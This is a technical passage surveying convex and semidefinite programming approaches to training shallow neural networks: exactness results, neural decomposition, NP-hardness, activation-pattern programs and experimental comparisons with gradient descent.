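- where the output on x_i is a₂ x_iᵀ(A − A′)x_i + a₁ x_i·(b − b′) + a₀(t − t′),
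- subject to tr A = t and tr A′ = t′,
- with Z and Z′ positive semidefinite.

Bartan and Pilanci prove that its minimum equals that of the non-convex problem whenever the network has at least rank Z + rank Z′ neurons, for an optimal pair Z, Z′. This is never more than 2(d + 1). They prove similar theorems for other architectures, each with its own upper bound on the critical width:

| Network | Penalty, with input weights of length 1 | Bound on critical width |
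|---|---|---|
| Degree two, one output | sum of absolute output weights | 2(d + 1) |
| Degree two, c outputs | same | 2(d + 1)c |
| Convolutional, K patches of q inputs | same | 2(q + 1)K² |
| Convolutional, averaging over pools of P patches | same | 2(q + 1)K²/P² |
| Square, one output | same, or cubes of all weights | d |
| Square, one output | weight decay | none, since the problem is NP-hard |

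None of the bounds depends on the number of training points n, whereas the ReLU bound nc grows with it. The matrices in the degree-two program don't grow with n either. For the 1,000 images of digits, with 20 features and 10 outputs, SDP-NN needs one matrix of order 2,030, while the degree-two program needs 20 matrices of order 21.

Networks with several outputs are easy to handle partly because the penalty is the sum of absolute output weights. Splitting a neuron that feeds three outputs into three neurons that feed one each leaves this sum unchanged, so with the squared loss and enough neurons, the problem separates into one problem per output. By contrast, weight decay gives a ReLU network an incentive to share neurons between outputs.

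### Turning the matrix back into neurons

A positive semidefinite Z always splits into terms ppᵀ, but a vector p describes a neuron only if it has the form h(u, 1) with u of length 1. In other words, the squares of its first d entries must add up to the square of its last entry. Let g(p) be the first quantity minus the second. The constraint tr A = t guarantees only that the values g(p) add up to zero. Bartan and Pilanci call their procedure for making each of them zero neural decomposition:

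1. Split Z into vectors p₁, …, p_r using its eigenvectors.
2. If g(p₁) is zero, set p₁ aside as a neuron. If not, find a p_j for which g has the opposite sign, which must exist because the values add up to zero.
3. Replace the pair with (p₁ + sp_j)/√(1 + s²) and (p_j − sp₁)/√(1 + s²). This leaves the sum of the two terms ppᵀ unchanged for every number s. Choose s so that g is zero for the first of the new vectors, and set that vector aside.
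4. Repeat with the remaining r − 1 vectors.

A suitable s exists because g changes sign between p₁ and p_j, so it must be zero somewhere in between. The cross term in the printed equation for s uses the ordinary dot product, but the product of the last coordinates should be subtracted, not added. The equation has a real solution either way. The step that takes the most computation is a single eigenvalue decomposition.

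For the three-point problem, one optimal solution is Z = 0.967 × diag(1, 1, 2), with Z′ = 0. Without the factor 0.967, the eigenvectors scaled by the square roots of their eigenvalues are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, √2). The values of g for these vectors are 1, 1 and −2, so none of them is a neuron.

- Mixing the first and third vectors with s = 1/√2 gives √(2/3) (1, 0, 1), which is a neuron, and (−1, 0, 2)/√3, for which g is −1.
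- Mixing (0, 1, 0) and (−1, 0, 2)/√3 with s = 1 gives √(2/3) (−½, √3/2, 1) and √(2/3) (−½, −√3/2, 1), which are both neurons.

The three neurons have input weights (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2), each pointing at a training point. Restoring the factor 0.967 gives each an output weight of 0.644. The network outputs 0.967 on every point and has a loss of 0.1967, like the two-neuron network above. The number of neurons depends on which optimal Z the solver returns. Here the optimal Z with b = 0 has rank 3, and another with b = (0.967, 0.967) has rank 2.

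### Where the argument fails for ReLU

The trace equation of the ReLU program is also a sum of one quadratic equation per neuron, α·β + ‖Mλ‖² = 0. The mixing procedure works for any single equation of this kind. If we drop all the sign conditions, every allowed Λ therefore splits into vectors that each satisfy the equation, and the relaxation is exact for a network made of such vectors. Their activations can have the wrong sign, so they aren't ReLU neurons. In the one-point example, the bound of 0.0736 without sign conditions equals the best loss of one such neuron. The relaxation therefore loses accuracy only because activations must be non-negative, not because it lifts the products of weights.

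That requirement means every neuron must satisfy 2n inequalities at once. Mixing two vectors to correct the sign of one entry can give another entry the wrong sign, and only complete positivity guarantees that a single rotation corrects every sign.

The dual problems differ in the same way. Checking a dual constraint means finding the neuron that responds most strongly to the training points, weighted by numbers z_i. For the square activation, the strongest response is the largest absolute eigenvalue of Σz_ix_ix_iᵀ. For a general degree-two activation, it is the maximum of a quadratic function on a sphere. The S-procedure, a classical result, replaces this maximum with one matrix inequality without loss, because the sphere is a single quadratic constraint. Bartan and Pilanci use it to derive their program as a lower bound, then use neural decomposition to show that a network attains the bound.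 For ReLU, Wang and Pilanci related the same search to Max-Cut.

### The regulariser decides whether the problem is tractable

Multiplying a squared neuron's input weights u by s and dividing its output weight v by s² changes neither its output nor its size |v|‖u‖². If the penalty is |v|^q + ‖u‖^q, its smallest value over all such scalings is a constant times the size to the power q/3. Penalizing the cubes of the weights (q = 3) therefore gives a penalty proportional to the size, which is the tractable case. Weight decay has q = 2 and gives the size to the power 2/3. For a ReLU neuron, whose size is |v|‖u‖, the power is q/2, so weight decay is linear in the size. Weight decay also causes no difficulty for squared neurons whose output weights are fixed, since the penalty is then linear in u_ju_jᵀ. Earlier work cited by Bartan and Pilanci showed that with fixed output weights and at least d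 neurons, every local minimum is global.

The 2/3 power favors networks with few neurons. One neuron of size 1 has a penalty of 1, while two neurons of size ½ have a total penalty of 2 × (½)^(2/3), or about 1.26. The average of two one-neuron matrices can therefore have a larger penalty than either of them, so the penalty isn't convex in Q.

Bartan and Pilanci use this preference to prove that training is NP-hard in the limit of weak regularisation, where the network must fit the data exactly with the smallest possible penalty. They encode the subset sum problem, which asks whether some of a given set of integers add up to a given total. For example, for the integers 3, 5 and 6 and the total 8, the first three training inputs are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), each with target 1/3, and the fourth is √3 (3, 5, 6), with target 4. With input weights of length 1, the first three points force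 the output weights to add up to 1. The penalty is then at least 1, with equality only for a single neuron. A single neuron must have input weights ±1/√3, and the fourth point requires (±3 ± 5 ± 6)² = 4. The signs in 3 + 5 − 6 = 2 satisfy this, and the integers with plus signs, 3 and 5, add up to 8. For a total of 7, the fourth target would be 0, no choice of signs works, and the minimum penalty is above 1. Computing the minimum therefore answers the subset sum question. The linear penalty also equals 1 for a fit with several neurons if all its output weights are positive, so its minimum does not answer the subset sum question.

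### Comparisons with gradient descent in 2021

Bartan and Pilanci ran all their 2021 experiments on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory. They solved the SDPs with SCS and trained the networks in PyTorch with momentum, keeping only the best learning rate. They report the training losses and times as curves.

One test used 100 Gaussian inputs with 10 features, targets generated by a 10-neuron network with square activation, and a penalty of 10⁻⁶. SGD with batches of 10 reached the SDP's value in some runs and stopped at local minima in others. A larger set of tests used 20 features, 10 to 500 training points and a penalty of 0.1. With 500 points, the optimal solution had 20 neurons for the square activation, 35 for a degree-two activation with one output (the bound is 42), and 75 for one with three outputs (the bound is 126). Gradient descent again missed the global minimum on some of these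 problems and took longer than the SDP.

The trained networks had exactly as many neurons as the SDP's solution. An optimal network of that size exists, so the difference in loss is entirely an optimisation gap, not a width gap. But gradient descent had no spare neurons, and the ReLU results on width suggest that it might have got stuck less often in a wider network.

On real classification data the solutions were also narrower than the bounds:

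| Dataset | Training points | Features | Outputs | Bound | Neurons found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 228 | 9 | 1 | 20 | 16 |
| Credit approval | 552 | 15 | 1 | 32 | 18 |
| Annealing | 638 | 31 | 5 | 320 | 172 |
| Statlog vehicle | 676 | 18 | 4 | 152 | 107 |

They approximated the ReLU on the interval from −5 to 5 with σ(t) = 0.09t² + 0.5t + 0.47 and compared test accuracies on 24 small binary classification datasets. The best of three SDPs with different polynomial coefficients, chosen after seeing the accuracies, beat a ReLU network trained with weight decay on 14 datasets and lost on 5. On its own, the SDP with the ReLU approximation won on 9 and lost on 10. A lower training loss didn't always give higher test accuracy. On the dataset spectf, gradient descent on the non-convex version of the same training problem reached 75 per cent accuracy and the SDP 60 per cent, although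 the two may have used different regularisation strengths.

The timings exclude the search for SGD's learning rate and, in the experiments with convolutional networks on images, two minutes of preparatory computation for the SDP.

### Quantised weights, adversarial training and learned activations

The gap can return when the weights must satisfy many constraints. *Training Quantized Neural Networks to Global Optimality via Semidefinite Programming* (Bartan and Pilanci, 2021) restricts every input weight to 1 or −1, which puts d equations u_k² = 1 on each neuron instead of one. Training is then NP-hard even for a single linear neuron, and finding the strongest neuron has the form of Max-Cut. Replacing uuᵀ with any positive semidefinite matrix that has ones on its diagonal gives a tractable SDP, but in general its optimal value is only a lower bound on the minimum training objective.

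They get further with neurons that compute (x·u)(x·w), where the entries of u and w are ±1. Their algorithm solves an SDP, draws pairs of vectors from a normal distribution, and keeps only the signs of their entries. The average product of the signs of two correlated normal variables is 2/π times the arcsine of their correlation. The algorithm chooses the correlations to cancel the arcsine, so the average of uwᵀ is proportional to the SDP's matrix. As the number of neurons grows, the network's outputs approach the SDP's. The total of the sampled output weights is larger by a constant factor than the SDP's penalty accounts for, so the construction matches the fitting error but not the penalty at a fixed strength. Each sampled neuron can be rewritten as three squared neurons with weights −1, 0 or 1.

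The SDP remains exact under adversarial training, which minimises the loss on the worst input within a distance r of each training point so that small deliberate changes don't alter the prediction. For a degree-two network, finding the worst case means minimising a quadratic function over a ball, and the S-procedure replaces this with one matrix inequality per training point. Kuelbs, Lall and Pilanci (2024), in *Adversarial Training of Polynomial and ReLU Activation Networks via Convex Optimization*, prove that the resulting SDP has the same minimum as the non-convex problem, at the same critical width. On the Wisconsin breast cancer data, the robust and standard networks both classified 99.3 per cent of unaltered test points correctly. Under the largest attack, the robust network classified 76.4 per cent correctly and the standard one 15.0 per cent. On the ionosphere data, the robust network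 was less accurate on unaltered points, at 80.3 per cent against 83.1 per cent. The attacks used a simple one-step method and changed each feature by up to a fixed amount, whereas the theorem concerns changes of bounded Euclidean length.

They also retrained the last layers of an image classifier on 1 per cent of the CIFAR-10 dataset. Under the strongest attack, accuracy rose from 17 to 30.8 per cent. They used the Adam optimiser for this instead of an SDP solver, so the result has no certificate of optimality.

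Zhang, Nie and Tang (2025), in *Learning Polynomial Activation Functions for Deep Neural Networks*, instead fix all the weights in networks with two or three hidden layers and learn the coefficients of the activation polynomials. The output is a polynomial in those coefficients, of higher degree because the layers multiply them together. A single SDP is therefore not always enough, so they use the moment hierarchy, the dual form of the sum-of-squares hierarchy. They have no general guarantee that a given level is exact, but a rank condition on the solution can certify it afterwards. In a small example with four coefficients, the first level did not meet this condition, and the second recovered the coefficients exactly. With 20 to 40 neurons per layer, at most six coefficients and slightly noisy data, the third level recovered the coefficients to within 0.007 in under half a minute.

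The loss averages each output's error over all training points, then takes the largest absolute value among these averages. Errors of 1 and −1 on two points cancel, so a certified minimum of zero doesn't mean the network fits every point. The method could still recover the coefficients in these tests because the networks had at least 20 outputs, more than the number of unknowns.

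## Can the true optimum be computed on small problems?

When SGD on a wide ReLU network stops above the value of SDP-NN, the difference can be a cone gap or an optimisation gap. Telling them apart requires the true optimum, F_CP. Exact programs that list activation patterns can compute F_CP when there are few patterns, as with two input features.

### One output: a vector for each pattern

A ReLU neuron's output on the training data is linear in its input weights as long as the neuron stays active on the same points. Let D be the n × n diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active point and a 0 for the others. Then max(0, Xu) = DXu whenever (2D − I)Xu ≥ 0. These n linear inequalities require the weighted sums Xu to be non-negative on the active points and non-positive on the rest, so the input weights u that satisfy them form a convex cone.

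In a network with one output, v is a number. If v is positive, only the product w = uv matters. The neuron's outputs are DXw, its weight decay is γ‖w‖ once the two layers are balanced, and w lies in the same cone as u. Two such neurons with the same pattern can merge into one by adding their vectors w. The sum stays in the cone, and by the triangle inequality its length is at most the sum of the two lengths. Each pattern D_i therefore needs only one vector w_i for positive output weights and one vector w_i′ for negative ones. Pilanci and Ergen (2020), in *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers*, proved that, at or above the critical width, training has the same minimum as this program:

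- minimise ‖Σ_i D_iX(w_i − w_i′) − y‖² + γ Σ_i (‖w_i‖ + ‖w_i′‖),
- subject to (2D_i − I)Xw_i ≥ 0 and (2D_i − I)Xw_i′ ≥ 0 for every pattern i.

Without the inequalities, this would be a group lasso, a regression that penalises the norm of each group of coefficients and so sets many groups entirely to zero. Each non-zero w_i gives a neuron with u = w_i/√‖w_i‖ and v = √‖w_i‖, and each non-zero w_i′ gives one with a negative output weight.

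In the example with training points at 1 and −1, there are two patterns, one for each point, with cones w₁ ≥ 0 and w₂ ≤ 0. Leaving out the negative output weights, which cannot help here, the objective is (w₁ − 1)² + (−w₂ − 1)² + 0.1(|w₁| + |w₂|). Its minimum is 0.195, at w₁ = 0.95 and w₂ = −0.95. Gradient descent could get stuck with both neurons on the same point, but in this program each pattern has its own variable, so if w₂ is zero, decreasing it immediately lowers the loss.

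### Counting the patterns

Each training point x_i splits the space of input weights in two along x_i·u = 0, and the patterns correspond to the regions between these boundaries. In the plane, n lines through the origin create at most 2n sectors. In general the number of patterns P is at most

2 Σ_k C(n − 1, k), with k running from 0 to r − 1,

where r is the rank of X and C(n − 1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n − 1. The bound is exact for points in general position. For a fixed rank it grows only like a power of n.

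The table applies the formula to the datasets that Prakhya and colleagues use, assuming that the rank equals the number of features.

| Dataset | Points | Features | Patterns, at most | Order of the matrix in SDP-NN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 25 | 2 | 50 | 57 |
| Spiral | 60 | 2 | 120 | 125 |
| Iris | 75 | 4 | 135,200 | 157 |
| Bank Notes | 685 | 4 | 1.1 × 10⁸ | 1,376 |
| Pima Indians | 383 | 8 | 4.5 × 10¹⁴ | 776 |
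| Ionosphere | 175 | 34 | 10³⁶ | 386 |
| MNIST | 1,000 | 20 | 1.4 × 10⁴⁰ | 2,030 |

The one-output program has 2dP variables and 2nP inequalities. For 25 points in the plane, that is 200 variables and 2,500 inequalities, but for data the size of Iris it is about a million variables and 20 million inequalities. The size of the program does not depend on the number of neurons, m. It is still a large improvement on the exact method that Pilanci and Ergen cite as the best before theirs, which searches over the patterns of all m neurons jointly and takes time of order 2^m n^(dm). For 25 points in the plane and ten neurons, that is about 10³¹ steps.

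### Several outputs

With several outputs, neurons that share a pattern no longer always merge. Suppose one of them feeds only the first output, another feeds only the second, and their input weights point in different directions. Together they produce D_iXV_i, where V_i is a d × c matrix of rank 2, and no single neuron can do that. In *Vector-output ReLU Neural Network Problems are Copositive Programs*, Sahiner and colleagues therefore give each pattern a whole matrix V_i and minimise

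‖Σ_i D_iXV_i − Y‖² + γ Σ_i N_i(V_i).

N_i(V) is the smallest total of ‖u‖‖v‖ over all ways of writing V as a sum of terms uvᵀ with every u in the cone of pattern i. Without the cone condition, N_i would be the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values of V, which is easy to compute. With the condition, N_i is still convex but hard to evaluate, because the u in every term must satisfy the same n inequalities. CP-NN's cone presents the same difficulty, but for matrices with 2n rows instead of d.

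Their solver avoids computing N_i by using the Frank–Wolfe method to build the network one neuron at a time. This method minimises a convex function over a convex set by repeatedly moving towards the most promising extreme point. The solver fixes a budget t for the total size of the neurons, then proceeds as follows.

1. Start with every V_i at zero.
2. Compute the residual E, which is Y minus the current outputs.
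3. For each pattern, find the unit vector u in its cone that maximises ‖EᵀD_iXu‖. This is the neuron that responds most strongly to the current errors, and its best output direction g is EᵀD_iXu scaled to length 1.
4. Take the strongest neuron over all patterns. At step k, shrink the existing network by the factor 1 − α, where α = 2/(2 + k), and add the new neuron with size αt.
5. Return to step 2.

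An outer search then adjusts t to minimise the squared error plus γt. In the two-point example with t = 1.9, starting from k = 0, the first four steps give the outputs (1.9, 0), (0.63, 1.27), (1.27, 0.63) and (0.76, 1.14), which zigzag slowly towards the optimum at (0.95, 0.95). Step 3 is a principal component problem with inequality constraints, and an existing algorithm solves it exactly in time of order nʳ. The whole method is therefore polynomial in n for data of fixed rank.

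### Relaxing each pattern separately

Frank–Wolfe always returns a real network, so its value approaches F_CP from above. Sahiner and colleagues also propose a relaxation that bounds F_CP from below. It lifts only the input weights, separately for each pattern, whereas SDP-NN lifts the activations and both layers of weights together. The lifted matrix for pattern i is U_i = Σuuᵀ, where the sum runs over the input weights u of the neurons with that pattern, and it has only d rows. In a network, every u in this sum lies in the cone of pattern i. The relaxation requires only that U_i is positive semidefinite and that (2D_i − I)XU_iXᵀ(2D_i − I) has no negative entries. The objective is the kernel formula derived above for SDP-NN, with A = Σ_i D_iXU_iXᵀD_i and tr U replaced by Σ_i tr U_i.

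This relaxation is never weaker than SDP-NN. For a neuron with pattern i, α = D_iXu and β = −(I − D_i)Xu, which are both linear in u. Applying these maps to each U_i and summing gives a lifted matrix on α, β and u. Its entries on α and β are non-negative because of the sign condition, the entries pairing α and β at the same data point are zero because no pattern marks a point as both active and inactive, and Xu = α − β holds by construction. Every solution therefore gives a feasible solution of SDP-NN with the same objective value. Listing the patterns improves accuracy, but the number of matrices grows with P.

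With two input features the relaxation is exact for any number of training points. The cone of a pattern is then a sector of the plane, and only the two inequalities at its edges matter, since the others follow from them. Write these two as Cu ≥ 0, where C is an invertible 2 × 2 matrix. The relaxation makes CU_iCᵀ a doubly non-negative 2 × 2 matrix, and every such matrix is a sum of terms zzᵀ with non-negative z. Setting u = C⁻¹z for each term writes U_i as a sum of terms uuᵀ with every u in the sector, which is what a network requires. (If all the points lie on one line through the origin, the sector is a half-plane, and flipping the signs of the eigenvectors of U_i is enough.)

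Sahiner and colleagues state that the relaxed and exact sets coincide for up to four features, citing Samuel Burer's tutorial among other sources. The tutorial, *A Gentle, Geometric Introduction to Copositive Optimization* (2014), does not support this when there are many training points. Burer uses the equality of doubly non-negative and completely positive matrices up to four rows to prove exactness for three-dimensional cones with three or four faces. The limit of four therefore applies to the number of inequalities that bound the cone, not to the number of features. A cone in the plane needs at most two inequalities, but in three dimensions a pattern's cone can have as many faces as there are training points.

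The equality can fail with only five points and three features, for example when the points form the regular pentagon (cos 72k°, sin 72k°, 0.899) for k from 0 to 4. Neighbouring points have an inner product of 1.118, non-neighbours have 0, and each point has 1.809 with itself. The relaxation therefore allows U = I for the pattern in which all five points are active. If the identity matrix were a sum of terms uuᵀ with Xu ≥ 0, then XXᵀ would be completely positive. But the entrywise product of XXᵀ and the Horn matrix sums to 5 × 1.809 − 10 × 1.118, or about −2.1, so XXᵀ is not completely positive. According to *Self-dual polyhedral cones and their slack matrices* (2022), every extreme 5 × 5 doubly non-negative matrix that is not completely positive has rank 3 and comes from a cone over a pentagon.

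A larger allowed set doesn't always lower the minimum, because neurons with other patterns may already achieve the same loss. But the minimum is not guaranteed to stay the same for Iris or Bank Notes, which have four features, or for a problem with two features and a bias term, which counts as a third.

### A lower bound from a trained network

The dual problem gives another lower bound, and it can start from a network that SGD has already trained. Let Z be any n × c matrix with

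‖Zᵀmax(0, Xu)‖ ≤ γ/2 for every unit vector u.

⟨Z, Y⟩ denotes the sum of the entrywise products of the matrices Z and Y, and E = Y − f(X) is the residual of an arbitrary network f.

1. Since ‖E − Z‖² is never negative, ‖E‖² ≥ 2⟨Z, E⟩ − ‖Z‖².
2. ⟨Z, E⟩ equals ⟨Z, Y⟩ − ⟨Z, f(X)⟩. By the condition on Z, neuron j contributes at most (γ/2)‖u_j‖‖v_j‖ to ⟨Z, f(X)⟩.
3. So 2⟨Z, f(X)⟩ is at most γ Σ_j ‖u_j‖‖v_j‖, which is never more than the network's weight decay. Adding the weight decay to both sides of step 1 cancels this term.

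The loss is at least 2⟨Z, Y⟩ − ‖Z‖² for every network of every width. Both papers on activation patterns prove that the best Z makes this bound equal to F_CP and is the residual of an optimal network.

A trained network's residual E, scaled down to meet the condition, is therefore a natural candidate for Z. Let M be the largest value of ‖Eᵀmax(0, Xu)‖ over unit vectors u, and set Z = sE with s = γ/(2M). When SGD has converged, scaling all the output weights up or down cannot lower the loss, so 2⟨E, f(X)⟩ equals the weight decay term. Substituting this into the bound shows that F_CP is at least s times the trained network's loss. If M exceeds γ/2 by one per cent, the network's loss is within about one per cent of the optimum.

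In the three-point problem, with points 120 degrees apart, targets of 1 and γ = 0.1, suppose training stops early with an output of 0.94 on every point, from three neurons that each point at a different training point. The loss is 0.2928. The residual on each point and M are both 0.06, so scaling the residual by 0.05/0.06 gives Z = 0.05 on every point. The lower bound is then 2 × 0.15 − 0.0075 = 0.2925, which equals F_CP. The network's loss is therefore at most 0.0003 above the optimum, whereas the SDP-NN value of 0.2762 would only guarantee that it is within 0.0166.

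The lower bound is loose when the network is far from optimal. In the two-point example, the stuck run has residuals of 0.05 and 1, so M = 1 and s = 0.05. The lower bound is about 0.1025, while F_CP is 0.195 and the run's loss is 1.0975. Scaling down the large residual also shrinks the other one, which was already correct. The search for M is still useful because the maximising u is −1, the neuron that would fit the point the run failed to fit. If M is larger than γ/2, adding a small neuron in the maximising direction lowers the loss. Otherwise, the search certifies the network.

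With two features, this search runs over a single angle θ. Within one sector the pattern is fixed, and ‖EᵀD_iXu‖² is a quadratic form in u, so it varies with θ as a constant plus a multiple of cos(2θ − φ) for some φ. Its maximum over the sector is at the top eigenvector of the form's 2 × 2 matrix if that direction lies in the sector, and otherwise at an edge. An exact answer takes at most 2n small calculations, one per sector. In higher dimensions, this is the search that Wang and Pilanci related to Max-Cut, but any upper bound on M still gives a valid, though weaker, certificate. The product of the largest singular values of E and X is always such a bound.

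Pilanci and Ergen remark that the dual of their program can bound how far a network trained by backpropagation is from the optimum. The Frank–Wolfe algorithm computes M in step 3 of every iteration, so it could output a lower bound along with its network with almost no extra computation. The experiments in both papers compare objective values instead.

### Comparisons with SGD on small data

The smallest test in the 2020 paper has five points on a line, at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, with targets 1, −1, 1, 1 and −1, and includes a bias term. Pilanci and Ergen ran SGD ten times at each of three widths, 8, 15 and 50 neurons. With few neurons, runs got stuck above the optimum, and more runs reached it as the width grew. Six neurons are always enough for five points and one output, so even the 8-neuron network can represent the optimum, and the gap in the stuck runs comes entirely from optimisation.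 The convex program took 1.2 seconds and SGD took 421 seconds.

A second test used 50 points in the plane, 50 neurons and the hinge loss. Most of the ten SGD runs ended slightly above the optimum. The reported objectives were 0.0032 for gradient descent and 0.0026 for the convex program. Fifty neurons are again enough to rule out a gap due to width. With a negative example moved close to the positive ones, every SGD run got stuck at a clearly higher objective.

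Frank–Wolfe also supplied the reference value in Sahiner and colleagues' 25-point test, described in the section on width. All five SGD runs with 10 neurons failed to reach this value, while SGD with 50 neurons nearly matched it. The points lie in the plane and have 50 activation patterns, as the formula predicts. A random network of 100 neurons generated the targets, and γ is 0.02 in the notation used here. Frank–Wolfe ran for 30,000 iterations. Sahiner and colleagues chose its budget t by starting from the total neuron size of SGD's solution and adjusting it by hand to 1.495.

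A poor choice of t can only make the Frank–Wolfe value too high, because the method always returns a network. The 10-neuron runs therefore did miss the optimum. The match at 50 neurons is weaker evidence because both values are upper bounds and one was tuned using the other. A search over 50 sectors for M would have settled whether they are optimal.

Their spiral test is stronger because it includes a lower bound. It uses 60 points in the plane, three classes, one output per class and the squared loss. They found 114 patterns rather than the maximum of 120, because some points are at the origin or share a line through it. SGD trained 1,000 neurons for 8,000 epochs, and Frank–Wolfe ran for 1,000 iterations with t again taken from SGD's solution. A first-order solver computed the relaxation, which gives the lower bound, with at most 20,000 iterations. All three values coincided at every strength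 of weight decay tested.

Because the relaxation is exact for two features, this agreement doesn't show how tight it is elsewhere. It does show that SGD reached F_CP on this dataset, to within solver accuracy. The network has 1,000 neurons, well above the 181 that are always enough for 60 points and three outputs. The width gap and the optimisation gap were therefore both close to zero for spiral data at these settings. Prakhya and colleagues later reran these methods alongside SDP-NN.

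### When one pattern is enough

Enumerating patterns is unnecessary if XXᵀ = I, which whitening the inputs achieves when there are at least as many features as training points. We can then replace any neuron's input weights u with u′ = Xᵀmax(0, Xu). Since Xu′ = max(0, Xu), the neuron's outputs on the training points are unchanged, and it is active or exactly at zero on each of them. The norm of its weights does not increase, because ‖u′‖ = ‖max(0, Xu)‖ ≤ ‖u‖. The single pattern with every point active therefore covers all neurons.

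If each target row also has a single 1 marking the point's class, one neuron per class is optimal, and the minimum loss is the sum of γ√n_k − γ²/4 over the classes, where n_k is the number of points in class k and γ is at most 2√n_k. Sahiner and colleagues derive the corresponding weights from a singular value decomposition. On 3,000 whitened CIFAR-10 images, their formula took 0.018 seconds to compute and gave the same loss as SGD on a network with 1,000 neurons.

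With other targets, the whitened problem still involves a completely positive matrix with n rows. The five-by-five example in the section on SDP-NN, where X is the identity, is one such problem with a cone gap. They tested the relaxation on such data by mapping 100 random noise inputs to 100 images, using handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 in separate tests. SGD and the relaxation agreed at almost every strength of weight decay. They attribute the mismatch at the weakest setting to numerical error, but a true cone gap would look the same. They also solved the relaxation with the Adam optimiser and a penalty for violated inequalities, which does not guarantee that the computed value is a lower bound.

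### Larger problems

Exact methods cannot avoid the growth with rank in the worst case. Pilanci and Ergen note that removing the exponential dependence on dimension would require P = NP, even for two neurons. Kim and Pilanci recall that, without weight decay, it is NP-hard even to approximate the best single neuron's error within a factor that grows faster than any power of log(nd). Zeger and Pilanci add that unregularised training is NP-hard even when the number of features is fixed, whereas the convex programs with weight decay take polynomial time in that case. Those programs also assume that the network has at least its critical width, so they do not solve the training problem for narrower networks.

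There are usually too many patterns to include them all, so the standard approach is to sample them. One draws random vectors g, records which training points each is active on, and solves the convex program with only those patterns. Kim and Pilanci call this a relaxation, but it removes neurons from the problem, so its value is an upper bound on F_CP. Their bound for gradient methods on Gaussian data, C√(log 2n) times the optimum (see the section on width), has a counterpart of the same form for the sampled program. An interior-point method solves the sampled program in order d³m³ time, where m is twice the number of sampled patterns.

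Their proof first drops the cone constraints, so that a neuron's pattern no longer depends on its weights, and shows that a modest random sample of patterns is enough for this easier problem. They then write each solution vector w as a difference of two vectors that do lie in the cone, which on Gaussian data increases the lengths by at most a factor of order √(log n). They build on a 2022 solver by Mishkin and colleagues that uses the same two stages. For 300 points, √(log 2n) is about 2.5, so the theorem allows the sampled program to have more than twice the optimal loss, though the loss in their experiments was much closer to optimal.

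In the test with 50 points in the plane, sampling 50 patterns gave an objective of 0.0028 in 1.5 seconds, while the full program took 118 seconds to reach 0.0026. On 106 CIFAR-10 images with 100 features, Pilanci and Ergen combined the patterns of a trained 12-neuron network with random ones and reached 0.0022, while gradient descent had reached 0.0042. Part of that improvement may come from extra width. Yin and Lesage-Landry (2026), in *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks*, note that a program with two vectors per pattern can produce twice as many neurons as patterns, so it solves a different problem from SGD. They also warn that the result depends on the sampled patterns and can be much worse than SGD's.

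Their own method keeps the width fixed. It starts from a trained network and fixes each neuron's activation pattern and output weight, leaving only the input weights free. For networks with weight decay, this is a convex problem whose allowed networks include the starting one, so its solution is never worse. They apply the same idea to networks with a penalty on the Lipschitz constant, the largest change in output per unit change in input, as a defence against adversarial inputs. Computing this constant exactly is NP-hard, so they use a known upper bound that takes the form of a matrix inequality. With the output weights and certain auxiliary variables fixed, the inequality is linear in the remaining unknowns, and training becomes a semidefinite program (SDP) that MOSEK can solve. Repeating the procedure never raises the objective. Because this SDP shrinks the set of allowed networks, whereas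 a relaxation would enlarge it, it can bring F_SGD down towards the optimum but gives no lower bound.

Restricting the network to sparse neurons also shortens the list of patterns. In the MNIST problem, a neuron that uses only two of the 20 features has at most 2,000 patterns on 1,000 images. There are 190 pairs of features, so at most 380,000 patterns cover all such neurons, compared with about 10⁴⁰ for unrestricted neurons. Fridovich-Keil and Pilanci (2025) use this kind of count in *A Recovery Guarantee for Sparse Neural Networks*. They prove that an algorithm that alternates gradient steps with setting all but the largest weights to zero can recover the weights of a hidden sparse network from its outputs on Gaussian inputs, if those weights meet certain conditions. For a network that isn't sparse, restricting the neurons to sparse ones again gives only an upper bound on F_CP.

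## How far below gradient descent does the relaxation lie on synthetic data, and why?

Prakhya and colleagues compared SDP-NN with SGD on two synthetic datasets, each with two input features. The relaxed value was 2 to 23 per cent below the SGD loss, depending on the data and the strength of weight decay. Exact methods also work with two features, which gives enough evidence to estimate how much each of the three gaps contributes.

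### The experiment

The datasets are the same two kinds that Sahiner and colleagues used. Random has 25 points and five outputs, and Spiral has 60 points in three classes. Prakhya and colleagues drew 100 Random datasets instead of one. The inputs were standard normal, as were the weights of the 100-neuron network that generated the targets. They excluded real data from this test because SGD has difficulty approximating the global optimum on it.

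They trained networks of 5 to 300 neurons and report the best of five starts in each setting. They used small steps and trained until convergence because they found that this came closer to the global solution. The initial step size was 10⁻⁵ on Random, with 500,000 iterations, and 10⁻³ on Spiral, with 8,000 iterations. Their lower bound is the dual value that MOSEK returned for SDP-NN. The table combines the losses and ratios from their preprint with the running times added in the conference version.

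| | Random, γ = 0.1 | Random, γ = 0.01 | Spiral, γ = 0.1 | Spiral, γ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, 5 neurons | 18.27 ± 5.76 | 11.78 ± 5.53 | 16.64 | 15.56 |
| SGD, 10 neurons | 8.60 ± 1.16 | 1.32 ± 0.25 | 16.59 | 15.21 |
| SGD, 100, 200 and 300 neurons (same loss at each width) | 8.09 ± 1.04 | 0.94 ± 0.12 | 16.59 | 15.16 |
| SDP-NN | 7.28 ± 0.98 | 0.76 ± 0.10 | 16.24 | 11.66 |
| Ratio | 89.93% | 80.66% | 97.84% | 76.90% |
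| SDP time (s) | 11.46 | 14.85 | 1,566.65 | 923.83 |

The ratio is the SDP-NN value divided by the loss of the 300-neuron network. On Random, the published ratios match the average SDP-NN value divided by the average SGD loss, so datasets with large losses count for more. The ± figures are standard deviations across the 100 datasets. They don't measure the uncertainty of the ratio, because a dataset with a high SGD loss probably also has a high SDP-NN value. Prakhya and colleagues don't report how much the ratio varies across datasets.

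On Random, the ratio depends on the number of neurons. If we divide by the loss of the 5-neuron networks instead of the 300-neuron ones, it is 40 per cent at γ = 0.1.

Spiral has about five times as many constraints as Random, so each interior-point step should take about 130 times as long, based on the cubic term in the operation count. The observed factor was 137 at γ = 0.1 and 62 at γ = 0.01.

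### Width explains none of the difference

Prakhya and colleagues note that the true ratio may be higher than reported, because SGD may stop at a local solution and 300 neurons may be fewer than the critical width.

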